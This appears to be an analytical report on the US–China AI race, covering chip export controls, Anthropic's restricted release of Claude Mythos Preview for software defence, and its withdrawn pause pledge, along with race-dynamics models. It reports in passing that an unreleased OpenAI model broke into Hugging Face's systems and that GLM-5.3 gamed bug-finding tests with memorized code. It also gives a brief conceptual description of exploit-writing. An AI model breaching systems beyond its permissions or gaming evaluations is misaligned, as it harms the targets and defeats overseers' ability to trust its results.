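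Much less is known about rented computing. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* gives a range of 670,000 to nine million H100 equivalents, which is too wide to be very informative, though even the low end matches the smuggling estimate. The low end looks more plausible. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* puts China's total at about 2.7 million, including Western cloud services, while Epoch AI's figures imply about 1.9 million for chips inside China. If the two counts cover similar dates, the difference could be roughly 800,000 rented equivalents. On these numbers, the November rule targets a route about as large as smuggling. But it may not cover chips in the United States, where Nanos and colleagues point out that Chinese companies can legally build data centers and use them from abroad. The House of Representatives passed a bill on remote access by 369 votes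 to 22 in January 2026, but the Senate had not passed it by May.

Chinese chips can replace only a small part of what the controls block. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, estimates that Huawei, China's main AI chipmaker, will produce 4 percent of Nvidia's total computing power in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027, even assuming very high production. Epoch AI attributes this to a shortage of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI processors need beside them. Using only Chinese-made memory, Huawei might stay near 1 percent through 2028. But Nvidia sells to the whole world, so these percentages understate Huawei's importance in China. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* found that after Nvidia's official exports paused, Huawei overtook it as the leading source of AI computing power in China, at least by rated speed. According to Tech Buzz China's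 *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*, DeepSeek's founder reportedly told investors that the company had been promised about 16,000 Huawei chips, equal to 4,000 of Nvidia's recent ones.

Gains from more efficient training methods are harder to measure. A laboratory that loses half its chips can make up the loss by finding a way to train with half the computation, but this doesn't narrow the gap with a leader that adopts the same method. Anthropic concedes that Chinese laboratories innovate but argues that their innovations haven't made up for the chip shortage. The months-long gap in model quality is consistent with that, although one might have expected seven times as much computing power to produce a longer gap.

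### Anthropic's two scenarios for 2028

Anthropic thinks Chinese laboratories stay close to American ones mainly through smuggled or rented chips and through distillation. It argues that if the United States closes both routes, American models could be 12 to 24 months ahead by 2028, when it expects AI capable of transforming economies and military power. In Anthropic's other scenario, the United States leaves these routes open or loosens the controls, and Chinese models stay a few months behind or catch up. China then makes up for slightly weaker models by deploying them faster and selling them more cheaply abroad.

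The essay makes a better case that export controls lengthen the US lead than it does for how much they lengthen it. Anthropic cites an estimate that stronger restrictions would leave the United States with about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI sector, but that ratio can't be converted directly into months of lead.

Gan's model of copying gives a rough test of the range. Let r be the speed of the rival's own research, compared with a leader at full speed, and c the share of the remaining gap that the rival closes each month by copying. The gap then settles at

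long-run gap = (1 − r) / c

If a rival is six months behind and half its progress comes from copying, r is 0.5 and c is one-twelfth, so the gap stays at six months. If tighter controls halved the pace of the rival's own research, as Moonshot's forecast suggests they could, the gap would widen. But a wider gap leaves more to copy, so it would level off at nine months. It would reach 18 months only if the United States also halved the rate of copying.

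| Effect on the rival | Long-run gap (months) | Gap after two years | Slack if the leader then stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 6 | 6 | 8 |
| Own research halved | 9 | 9 | 16 |
| Own research and copying halved | 18 | 14 | 28 |

Only the last row reaches Anthropic's range by late 2028, and it reaches only the lower end of that range. This supports Anthropic's view that chip controls need to come with action against distillation, though both halvings are assumptions. Slack grows faster than the gap because the rival is both further behind and slower to catch up. The extra months of slack disappear if the controls fail during the halt.

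### Self-sufficiency and the chances of an agreement

Critics of the controls worry that a ban on Nvidia's chips will give Chinese chipmakers customers who would otherwise have bought American chips, and revenue to develop better ones. Rhodium Group's *All In*, an analysis of the October 2023 rules, describes them as a bet that time and innovation favor the United States even as China hurries to replace American technology. There are signs that Chinese chipmakers are advancing as critics feared. In 2023 Huawei sold a phone with a processor more advanced than the controls were meant to allow. It expected $12 billion in AI chip revenue in 2026, up from $7.5 billion in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China's AI chip crown in 2026* (2026).

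Anthropic replies that China was already spending heavily on chips before the controls began, and that controls on chipmaking equipment keep its factories behind. China's conduct supports the first point. After Washington lifted its restrictions on the H20 in July 2025, China restricted imports of the chip, apparently to protect its chipmakers' market whether or not the United States was willing to sell. Selling more chips would also have strengthened Chinese laboratories immediately. The think tank IFP estimated that exports of the B30A, a stronger Nvidia chip, would give them supercomputers as powerful as American ones at a similar price.

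The disagreement is partly about whether dangerous capabilities will arrive before China's chip industry matures. Huawei's revenue can grow by 60 percent a year while its share of world computing power falls, because Nvidia is growing too. If the dangerous capabilities arrive around 2028, a Chinese chip industry that matures in the 2030s will be too late to affect this lead much. If they arrive later, the controls may have helped create a rival that no longer depends on foreign chips.

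That would also make a coordinated cap harder to enforce. A few companies outside China now control the most advanced chipmaking, which gives other governments something to withhold from a country that breaks an agreement. A self-sufficient China would be immune to that pressure. The controls may also make China less willing to negotiate. Rhodium Group notes that the 2023 rules were based on the assumption that diplomacy could contain an intensifying cycle of retaliation. Beijing may be warier of a proposal to limit AI when it comes from a government that is already trying to hold back China's AI industry, and a cap that slowed both countries equally would preserve the American lead.

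Anthropic takes the opposite view, that talks on safety have the best prospects when the United States is far ahead. A country with few chips does have reason to accept a limit on a rival with many. It would also want the export controls relaxed in return, so Washington could use them to negotiate. But that works only if Washington is willing to give some of them up, and Anthropic wants it to keep tightening them and widen the lead. Nobody can observe how China would have behaved without the controls, so the evidence on how they affect talks is weaker than the evidence on how they affect chip production.

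### What the United States would do with a longer lead

The main provisions of the November rule apply to exporters, data centers and chipmakers. They do not require American AI developers to slow down or do more safety work. BIS (2026) says the rule is meant to protect national security and stop Chinese companies from using remote access to get around existing restrictions. Anthropic asks policymakers to close the gaps in the controls, deter distillation and promote exports of American AI. These requests also do not specify how the country would use the time gained.

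Anthropic expects a longer lead to help with safety. It argues that a close race pushes companies to release models without careful testing and makes governments reluctant to regulate. It also thinks it matters who leads, and cites a CAISI test in which a DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests when a common jailbreak was used, compared with 8 percent for American models. But a longer lead over China does not help a single company whose American competitors are only weeks behind.

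Without a commitment to slow down, the controls could even make dangerous capabilities arrive sooner. IFP points out that when chips are scarce, selling more to China leaves fewer for buyers elsewhere. By the same logic, chips that China can't buy may go to American companies and let them train larger models sooner.

The AI Futures Project's August 2026 proposal to pace frontier AI development in the United States would commit the country to using some of its lead, partly to protect its models from theft. Export controls would let the country carry out such a plan while giving up less of that lead. In Gan's model, if the controls halved both the rival's own research and its copying, American companies could all slow to half speed and the gap would hold at six months. Each year at that pace would delay a given capability by six months. If the controls slowed only the rival's own research,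 American companies could slow only to three-quarters speed while holding the same gap, and each year would delay the capability by three months.

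## The restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find flaws in software and turn them into working attacks. The model gave Anthropic a lead in hacking ability. Anthropic did not sell it to the public. Through a program called Project Glasswing, it gave access to selected organizations so they could fix as many flaws as possible before other developers had models of similar strength. The program gives some idea of how much safety work fits into a lead of a few months.

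### Who received the model, and why so few

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* names eleven launch partners, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software also received access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups. In June it added about 150 organizations from more than 15 countries, in industries such as power, water and healthcare, according to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

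An attacker needs to be able to discover a vulnerability and write an exploit for it. Suppose a program sets aside room for a 100-character name but never checks the length. Discovering the vulnerability means noticing the missing check. Writing an exploit means finding an overlong name that overwrites the neighboring memory so that the program runs the attacker's commands. A defender can often repair the flaw without writing an exploit. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) gives Mythos Preview's skill at writing exploits, and at combining them into complete attacks, as a main reason for restricting it.

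Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) supports that reason. It combined about fifteen hacking tests, mostly about exploits, and put the model seven months ahead of the earlier trend, with a range of three to 13 months. It found weaker evidence of a leap in finding vulnerabilities, because older models were already good at it.

### What the defenders repaired

Firefox is the best-documented success. Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in version 150 of the browser while testing Mythos Preview, according to Anthropic's May 22 progress report, *Project Glasswing* (2026). An earlier Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.6, had found 22 in two weeks (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox’s security*, 2026). Anthropic also reports that Mozilla fixed more security bugs in Firefox in April than in all of 2025. But Mozilla was unusually well placed,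 since it has paid engineers, controls its own code and can send updates straight to users.

By May 22 the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws that they rated high or critical in severity. Cloudflare, which handles much of the web's traffic, found 400 of them. Anthropic did not publish how many the partners had fixed, but there are indirect signs of a lot of repair work, such as a Palo Alto Networks release with over five times the usual number of patches. Epoch AI found that the number of serious vulnerabilities published by 21 large organizations was 142 percent above their 2025 baseline in April and 262 percent above it in May.

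Some of this increase may have come from higher spending rather than from the model itself. Epoch AI points out that defenders might have found many of the same flaws by spending much more on older models. The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited tool for transferring data, had already used several AI scanners on it, and Mythos Preview then found one minor vulnerability. If their experience is typical, defenders could have started much of the work before April, without exclusive access to any model.

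Repairs went much more slowly in open-source software, which volunteers often maintain. Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 projects itself. For most findings, a security firm then had to reproduce the flaw, rate it, check that nobody had already fixed it and write a report. The project's maintainers then had to design a patch, and users had to install it. Maintainers took two weeks on average to patch a serious flaw, and some asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. By May 22 they had patched 75 of the 530 serious flaws Anthropic had reported. The security writer Bruce Schneier complained that almost nothing had been patched and that outsiders couldn't check the data (Schneier, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*). Anthropic answered the first complaint by saying that most reports were still within the industry's usual 90-day window for repairs.

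### The first American rival

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Mythos Preview on the 32-step attack on a simulated company network that it later used to test Kimi K3. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model was the first to complete the attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6.

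OpenAI's GPT-5.5 came out the same month, at most 23 days after the announcement, and also completed the attack three times in ten. By that measure, Anthropic's lead over its nearest American rival lasted about three weeks. But AISI's first test used an early version of Mythos Preview. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* and Epoch AI, the version that Glasswing partners received succeeded six times in ten and also completed a second simulated attack that GPT-5.5 failed every time.

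Ten attempts are too few to tell whether one model is better than the other at the first attack. If they were equally good, a difference of three successes or more would turn up by chance about 37 percent of the time. Epoch AI's combined index is better evidence, and it puts GPT-5.5 two to three months ahead of trend and Mythos Preview seven months ahead.

A closer match probably came in the summer. UK AISI and CAISI wrote in their assessment of K3, published in July and updated on August 12, that the best publicly released closed models had completed the company attack six and seven times in ten. They did not name the models, but one was probably GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's strongest public model at the time. If so, an American rival had matched the partners' version within about four months.

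These American models were less of an immediate threat than one would expect from their scores, because the testers switched off the safeguards that the public versions use to block hacking requests. For defenders, the more important deadline was the arrival of a comparable open-weight model, because anyone who downloads the weights can remove its safeguards.

### The first Chinese and open-weight rival

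As early as June, the headline of SecureWorld's *Alert* claimed that the Chinese model GLM-5.2 had just matched Mythos at finding bugs. Even if true, the claim didn't extend to whole attacks. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found GLM-5.2 comparable to Opus 4.6 on short tasks and to the even older Opus 4.5 on simulated networks. Kimi K3 did better in July but was still far behind the best American models.

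GLM-5.3, which Z.ai announced on August 14, came much closer. It scored 84.5 percent on CyberGym, higher than Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). In CyberGym, a model gets a description of a known flaw and must write code that crashes the program. Epoch AI considers the test nearly saturated, so a high score is weak evidence of who is ahead.

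GLM-5.3 was clearly behind Claude Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, on harder exploit tests. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports ExploitBench scores of 54.4 percent for GLM-5.3 and 78.0 percent for Mythos 5. In a six-hour test on another benchmark, GLM-5.3 completed 130 tasks and Mythos 5 completed 247. Most of that gap would remain in a comparison with the April model, Mythos Preview, because Mythos 5 is only modestly better at hacking.

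Two later assessments disagree about how close GLM-5.3 was to Mythos. In late September Anthropic, which wants tighter restrictions on Chinese laboratories, called GLM-5.3's hacking abilities Mythos-class (Ahmed, 2026, *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities*). A month later the security firm Irregular published tests of the model on 13 simulated attacks. It completed three of them at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model (Pogorelec, 2026, *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*).

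Irregular's figure can be roughly compared with Anthropic's for Mythos Preview, which completed 29.2 percent of its runs on the same set of tests. Even if GLM-5.3 had succeeded on every attempt at the three scenarios it completed, its rate would have been 3/13, or 23 percent. Unless the scenarios changed between the two evaluations, GLM-5.3 was still weaker than Mythos Preview at carrying out complete attacks.

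Irregular also found that memorization can inflate scores on bug-finding tests that use public code. In about 80 percent of the successful runs that Irregular examined, GLM-5.3 had drawn on code memorized in training, which makes it easier to spot a flaw that testers have inserted. Irregular had seen closed models do this too, so the problem makes all such scores less reliable without necessarily favoring the Chinese model.

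A near match therefore came a little over four months after April 7, or closer to five if measured to August 28, the planned release date for GLM-5.3's weights. For complete attacks, the gap was probably longer than six and a half months, because GLM-5.3 still appeared to trail when Irregular published its results. The evidence that no Chinese model had caught up before August is fairly strong, because government testers had examined both earlier candidates. It is less certain how close GLM-5.3 came, because most of its August scores came from Z.ai. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to reach this level within six to 12 months, so the first near match came somewhat early.

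### How much was finished by then

Only the open-source figures include a running count of repairs. Openwall (2026) preserves the totals from May, and *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) gives the totals from a late-August update, just before the planned release of GLM-5.3's weights.

| Event | Days after April 7 | Open-source flaws known to be patched |
|---|---|---|
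| GPT-5.5 released | 23 at most | fewer than 100 |
| Kimi K3 announced | 100 | between 97 and 421 |
| GLM-5.3 announced | 129 | 421 at most |
| GLM-5.3 weights due | 143 | about 421 |
| Anthropic's count of November 2 | 209 | 629 |

By late August Anthropic's models had produced 26,153 candidate flaws, and maintainers had patched 421, fewer than 2 percent. That percentage understates how complete the work was, because many candidates are minor or turn out not to be security flaws. Garrity found that Claude had rated 91.5 percent of one group of findings high or critical, while the maintainers gave those ratings to only 51.3 percent. But the count of 421 may be too high, since Anthropic's detailed ledger listed only 202 fixes at the time.

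The backlog kept growing after the rivals arrived. By November 2, Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws, and 629 had been patched (Anthropic, 2026). Between May and November, maintainers patched about 100 a month while Anthropic sent them about 650 new reports a month. At that pace, the 4,458 unpatched reports would take nearly four years to clear, even if Anthropic sent no more. The actual time is probably shorter, because Anthropic misses some patches and maintainers will decide that some flaws don't need one. The totals also include findings by other Claude models.

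Four months was short given the normal timetable for repairs. Under the 90-day convention, a flaw found after May 16 hadn't yet reached its deadline when Z.ai announced GLM-5.3. The shortest estimate of the lead over OpenAI, three weeks, is less than a quarter of those 90 days. A patch also protects nobody until users install it, and Anthropic's count doesn't measure how many have.

So the lead was long enough for a well-staffed company to fix the worst flaws in its own product, as Mozilla did, but far too short for open-source software as a whole. Anthropic had said at the launch that defending the world's computer systems might take years (Constellation Research's *Anthropic launches Project Glasswing, Claude Mythos Preview in AI cybersecurity push*).

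### A delay in release, not in development

Anthropic did not slow its research for Project Glasswing. On June 9, nine weeks after announcing Mythos Preview, it released Mythos 5 to approved organizations and Fable 5, a model of similar strength with added safeguards, to the public. The restricted release bought no time in the sense used for compute caps, because no capability arrived later than it otherwise would have. Anthropic also lost none of its lead, except perhaps through lost sales. A company that stopped training for four months to do the same repair work would have lost much more of its lead.

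Continued development also made the defenders' task harder. In February AISI estimated that the length of hacking tasks the best models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, it would have grown by almost 90 percent between April 7 and August 14. Defenders who fixed every flaw Mythos Preview could find might still have flaws that only a stronger model could find. If the whole industry had paused, the AI capabilities they had to defend against would have stayed the same while they worked.

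Keeping the model from the public prevented rivals from distilling it through ordinary accounts, but this doesn't seem to have held Z.ai back much. Its model card, *GLM-5.3*, attributes every gain over GLM-5.2 to further training of the same base model, and Axios reports that Z.ai let the model practice hacking in controlled environments. Z.ai may still have learned from other American models that were on sale.

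The restriction also kept the model from defenders Anthropic had not selected. Anyone who uses Firefox benefits from Mozilla's access, but a hospital with custom software benefits only if someone examines that software. About 200 organizations had access after the June expansion, and Anthropic thinks hundreds of thousands of organizations will eventually need tools this strong. Safeguards on public models can also block defenders. The AI company Hugging Face said it used GLM-5.2 to investigate a breach after leading American models refused to help.

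OpenAI's wide release of GPT-5.5 is only weak evidence that the restriction was unnecessary. Some skeptics doubt the need for it because no catastrophe followed that release, but GPT-5.5 was weaker at exploits than the version Anthropic held back, and a few months is a short time in which to judge the risk of a rare disaster.

Z.ai did something similar in August, giving GLM-5.3 to selected security partners first and holding back the weights for two weeks. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, told Baptista and Chen that he knew of no earlier case of a Chinese laboratory publicly giving safety as its reason for such a delay. Maintainers also needed about two weeks, on average, to patch a serious flaw found by Mythos Preview.

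## Anthropic's withdrawn promise to pause alone

Anthropic kept building stronger models while it held Mythos Preview back from the public. Its published policy had been to stop training if its safety measures fell too far behind, but it withdrew that promise on February 24, 2026, six weeks before it announced Mythos Preview. It argued that if one company pauses alone, less careful rivals may take the lead.

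### What the old policy promised

Anthropic first published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The last version before the change, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), matched each dangerous ability with a set of protections. If a model could significantly help someone with an ordinary science degree make a biological weapon, for example, Anthropic had to apply its "ASL-3" protections against misuse and against theft by criminals. If a model could dramatically speed up AI research, Anthropic needed security strong enough to stop a foreign state from stealing the model.

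If a model reached such a threshold before the protections were ready, Anthropic would look for a stopgap that gave the same level of assurance. If it found none, it would withdraw the model from use or delete its weights. It would also compare any model still in training with the one that had crossed the threshold, and pause training if the new model was at least as capable. Anthropic added that it should rarely need the harsher steps.

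A footnote allowed Anthropic to lower its own requirements if another developer was about to cross a threshold without equivalent protections and this posed a serious risk to the world, because Anthropic's own contribution to the danger would be small. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organization GovAI, traces how this exception grew. In 2023 it covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless actor close to causing a global catastrophe. The second version extended it to any developer that crossed a threshold without equivalent protections. So the promise to pause was already conditional, although many people inside and outside the company took it as binding.

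### The conditions under which Anthropic still promises to delay

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) no longer contains the general pledge to hold back models until safeguards make the risk acceptable. Anthropic keeps its ASL-3 protections whatever its rivals do. It now recommends security against the most capable states for the whole industry but does not promise to achieve it alone. In return, it publishes a list of safety goals, which it calls public goals rather than hard commitments, and a report on the risks of its models every three to six months.

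An appendix on competitors still contains a promise to delay. The wording is the same in version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on July 8. The last row below shows a case the appendix leaves out.

| Situation | Anthropic's promise | When a delay ends |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic has or will imminently have a "highly capable" model, and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | Delay development and release as needed to make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | When it has the argument, or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
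| Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make a strong safety argument | Delay as needed to match or exceed their risk reduction | When it has matched them |
| A competitor has a much better protection that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | A significant effort to match it | No delay promised |
| A competitor is close, and its safety is weak or unknown | None | No delay promised |

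Version 3.4 sets a very high bar for "highly capable". A model qualifies if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because AI is doing the research. In Anthropic's example of doubling, the effective scale of training grows 81-fold in a year instead of the normal 9-fold. Excellence at hacking, which Mythos Preview had, would not by itself trigger either of the first two promises.

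Under the first promise, Anthropic would give up part of its lead by pausing. The obligation would end once the lead was no longer significant, before a rival caught up. Public scores have put the leading American companies within weeks of each other, so Anthropic might never have clear evidence that it is far enough ahead for the promise to take effect.

Anthropic can still choose to pause in other cases. Anthropic (2026) clarified this in April, and the July text adds that it would "strongly consider" doing so. But rivals and regulators can't base their plans on a decision the company hasn't made.

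### Anthropic's reason and the critics' answer

Anthropic's main argument is that if one developer stopped to improve its safeguards while others carried on without them, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic concedes that this had not yet happened as of February. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead" (Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* (2026)). According to Semafor, the head of Google DeepMind had recently voiced similar doubts about whether any one company could slow down without regulators.

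Two further reasons have less to do with rivals. First, the strictest protections may be out of reach. In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) cites the think tank RAND, which judged that security against the most capable states is not currently possible and would probably need government help. Second, nobody could tell when a model had crossed a line. Anthropic's models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company couldn't make a strong argument that they were safe, but the results didn't prove that they were dangerous. Williams and Freund add that the old policy gave a company a reason not to declare a model dangerous, since it would then have to pause.

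The critics mostly accept that the old promise was unworkable, but they object that people relied on it. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, quotes Oliver Habryka, who says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy was a binding commitment. Habryka thinks Anthropic was right to abandon the policy but should still answer for breaking its word. thezvi argues that the change makes future agreements harder, both between companies and with governments, because later commitments from any of them will carry less weight. thezvi also says the old exception let Anthropic relax its standards once a careless rival had reached a threshold or was about to, whereas now Anthropic may cross one first.

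Williams and Freund worry that a published risk report won't get the same attention as a real pause by a leading company, which would have shown governments that the danger was serious. They also point out that, by its own logic, Anthropic should push much harder for regulation. Still, they mildly favor the change. They value the added transparency of the risk reports and safety goals, and they think it better to be honest about constraints than to keep a commitment the company won't follow. They are less concerned than others about the lost promise, partly because they already doubted that Anthropic would pause.

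Anthropic's promise to pause alone would probably have gained little time. A pause by one company with a lead of weeks would have delayed dangerous capabilities by weeks, and the old exception allowed Anthropic not to pause if a careless rival was close. The damage to trust from withdrawing the promise is harder to measure but may matter more, since any longer delay depends on companies believing each other.

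### Similar clauses at OpenAI and Google

In April 2025, before Anthropic's rewrite, OpenAI announced an exception of its own. It said it might adjust its safety requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It set four conditions: it would first confirm that the risks had really changed, then publicly acknowledge the adjustment, judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew immediate criticism.

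In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) still described its Preparedness Framework, which contains this clause, as the foundation of its approach to severe risks. In August it announced that it was rewriting the framework, after one of its unreleased models had broken into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face (Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026)). The rewrite may change or remove the clause on rivals.

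The 2025 text of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* is looser. It argues that some protections do society little good unless every relevant developer adopts them. Google presents these protections as recommendations to the industry and warns that its own adoption may depend on what others do. Unlike OpenAI, Google lists no tests that it must pass before holding back.

OpenAI begins with a requirement that it may lower, Google makes its requirement depend on others, and Anthropic now begins with a modest requirement that it may raise. None of the three firmly promises to stop if a careless competitor is close behind, which is when a company would lose the most by stopping.

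### Why two companies race when both would rather slow down

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* compares the companies' position to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by acting selfishly whatever the other does, yet both end up worse off than if they had cooperated.

Suppose two companies compete for a market worth 100. If they move at the same speed, they split it evenly. If one races while the other slows, the racer takes 90. A catastrophe would leave both with nothing, and its probability is 10 percent if both slow, 30 percent if one races and 50 percent if both do. Each company's payoff is its share of the market multiplied by the chance of avoiding catastrophe. Company A's payoff comes first.

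| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A slows | 45, 45 | 7, 63 |
| A races | 63, 7 | 25, 25 |

A does better by racing whether B slows (63 instead of 45) or races (25 instead of 7). The same is true for B, so both race and get 25, when both could have had 45 by slowing. The old promise committed Anthropic to accepting something like the 7, unless it invoked the exception.

The result depends on how dangerous the companies believe racing is. If the risk rises to 60 percent with one racer and 70 percent with two, racing against a company that slows yields 36, less than the 45 from slowing too. Neither company then has a reason to race if it trusts the other to slow. A company that doesn't trust the other still races, because racing yields 15 and slowing yields 4. Evidence of danger could therefore partly substitute for an agreement. Anthropic had hoped that its thresholds would produce such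 evidence, but it says the tests were too ambiguous.

A company could also want to win more than it fears the risk. If a company that is behind expects little from an even split, it may see the leader's pause as an opportunity. In that case, no promise from the leader will persuade it to slow down.

### The model in "Racing to the Precipice"

The payoff table allows only two choices and two companies. *Racing to the Precipice* (Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, 2013) models any number of teams, each deciding how much safety to give up for speed.

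Each of n teams has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest value of c − s wins the race. Its AI is safe with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone. The larger μ is, the more the race depends on capability rather than on skimping on safety. Teams also differ in how much they mind losing. A team values its own safe success at 1, a rival's safe success at 1 − e and a disaster at 0, where e measures the enmity between teams. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who succeeds, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's safe success as bad as a disaster.

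The case in which everyone knows everyone's capability is the easiest to follow. Suppose the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ and chooses safety s. If the second team lets the leader win, it gets (1 − e)s. To overtake, it must cut its own safety to just below s − Δ, and that is then also its chance of success. It stays behind as long as

(1 − e)s ≥ s − Δ, which means s ≤ Δ / e

The highest safety level the leader can choose is its lead divided by enmity (e). If the lead is 0.1 and e is 0.5, that level is only 0.2.

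If each team knows only its own capability, it chooses s = c / (1 + e(n − 1)). If no team knows any capability, including its own, every team chooses s = μ / (ne). Safety can't exceed 1 in any of the three cases. With μ = 2, the formulas give the following chances of disaster, which illustrate the model and are not estimates for real companies.

| Teams | Enmity | No knowledge | Own capability only | All capabilities known |
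|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More teams and more enmity both raise the risk, except that at very low enmity, when teams know only their own capability, an extra team can lower it because the best of three teams is likely to be more skilled than the best of two. Knowing about rivals can raise the risk too. A team that doesn't know where it stands has no reason to gamble, but one that knows it is slightly behind can see that a small cut in safety might win the race. In other cases this knowledge lowers the risk. With μ = 1, two teams and enmity of 0.5, full knowledge reduces it from 56 to 42 percent, because some leaders learn that they are far enough ahead to be careful.

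Some of the assumptions fit today's companies well. Several teams are close together, each can judge roughly where it stands from published test scores, and a large enough disaster would hurt them all. Enmity is probably higher between countries than between American companies. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that authoritarian states must not be allowed to build AI first, which corresponds to a high value of e in the model.

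The assumption of a single finish line has fit the AI race badly so far. Different companies have repeatedly taken the top public score, and none of the leading companies has dropped out. A company that loses one round can slow down or speed up in the next, and can reward or punish what its rivals did. The assumption would fit much better if one company's AI began to improve itself so quickly that others could never catch up. Anthropic defines a highly capable model in similar terms, so its remaining promises would begin just as the real race became most like the modeled one.

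The model also treats safety only as something that slows a company down. But customers pay for reliable products, and strong security protects a company's lead from theft. To the extent that safety helps a company compete, the pressure to cut it is weaker than the formulas imply.

### Can a careful leader pull its rivals upward?

Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, builds on that last point with what he calls a "Race to the Top", in which a company becomes known for a responsible practice and its rivals copy it to avoid losing staff and customers. Amodei says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic. He reports that once a few recruits have done so, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. He admits that the effect is stronger when the careful company is in the lead, but that leading also speeds up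 everyone else.

There is decent evidence that some practices spread this way. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of Anthropic's first one, and Williams and Freund count 11 other companies that eventually did. California, New York and the European Union then made such frameworks part of their rules for frontier developers. Some companies also began to filter requests related to biological weapons, as Anthropic had. Z.ai's staged release of GLM-5.3 in August resembled Anthropic's handling of Mythos Preview.

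But none of these practices slows a company down much. Publishing a framework takes almost no time away from development, and Z.ai gave up two weeks. The evidence is much weaker that companies adopt each other's practices when doing so would make them fall behind. No rival answered Anthropic's old promise with an unconditional promise to pause, and OpenAI released GPT-5.5 widely within weeks of the Mythos announcement. Exceptions may have spread as readily as safeguards did. Anthropic widened its own in October 2024, and Google and OpenAI published theirs within the following six months. The timing doesn't prove copying, since all three faced the same competition.

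Amodei's evidence about recruits comes from his own company, and he doesn't say which practices he means. But he says Anthropic has at many points given up revenue or a substantial part of its lead for its mission. The question for a compute cap is whether rivals would make similar sacrifices in response. The cases so far suggest that they copy a leader's safeguards more readily than its delays.

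### The June 2026 call for a pause that companies can verify

On June 4, 2026, Anthropic argued that the world should have "the option to slow or temporarily pause" frontier development, which its new policy lacked. It made the argument in a post by its co-founder Jack Clark and Marina Favaro, the head of its research institute. Anthropic also warned that AI systems might soon design their own successors. By then, Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the company's code. Anthropic did not announce a pause in the post. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic urges industry coordination to allow for a 'pause' in AI development*, it wanted a system that would let each developer check that its rivals had slowed down and that nobody was secretly using the pause to get ahead.

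Checks of this kind would change the payoff table. If A can detect within days that B has resumed racing, A can resume too, and B gains a few days' advantage instead of most of the market. The checks have to catch a cheating company before it can take the lead, which leaves little time when companies are weeks apart. They would also make Anthropic's second promise usable, since it applies only when there is strong evidence about every relevant competitor. The warning in *Racing to the Precipice* is about knowing how capable rivals are, not whether they are keeping to a limit, so it doesn't settle whether these checks would help.

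OpenAI had taken a different position in a report published the day before, on June 3. It argued that democratic governments must ultimately set the rules and that no single lab, company or interest group should decide the pace of AI. The two positions are partly compatible, since a government could enforce the checks that Anthropic wants, but they differ on who should begin. OpenAI's approach avoids a private deal among competitors but leaves the timing to legislatures, and Anthropic had complained in February that governments were moving slowly. By late summer the gap had narrowed. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said he had discussed the need to slow development with White House officials, and over 1,200 employees of leading companies had signed a petition for an international framework.

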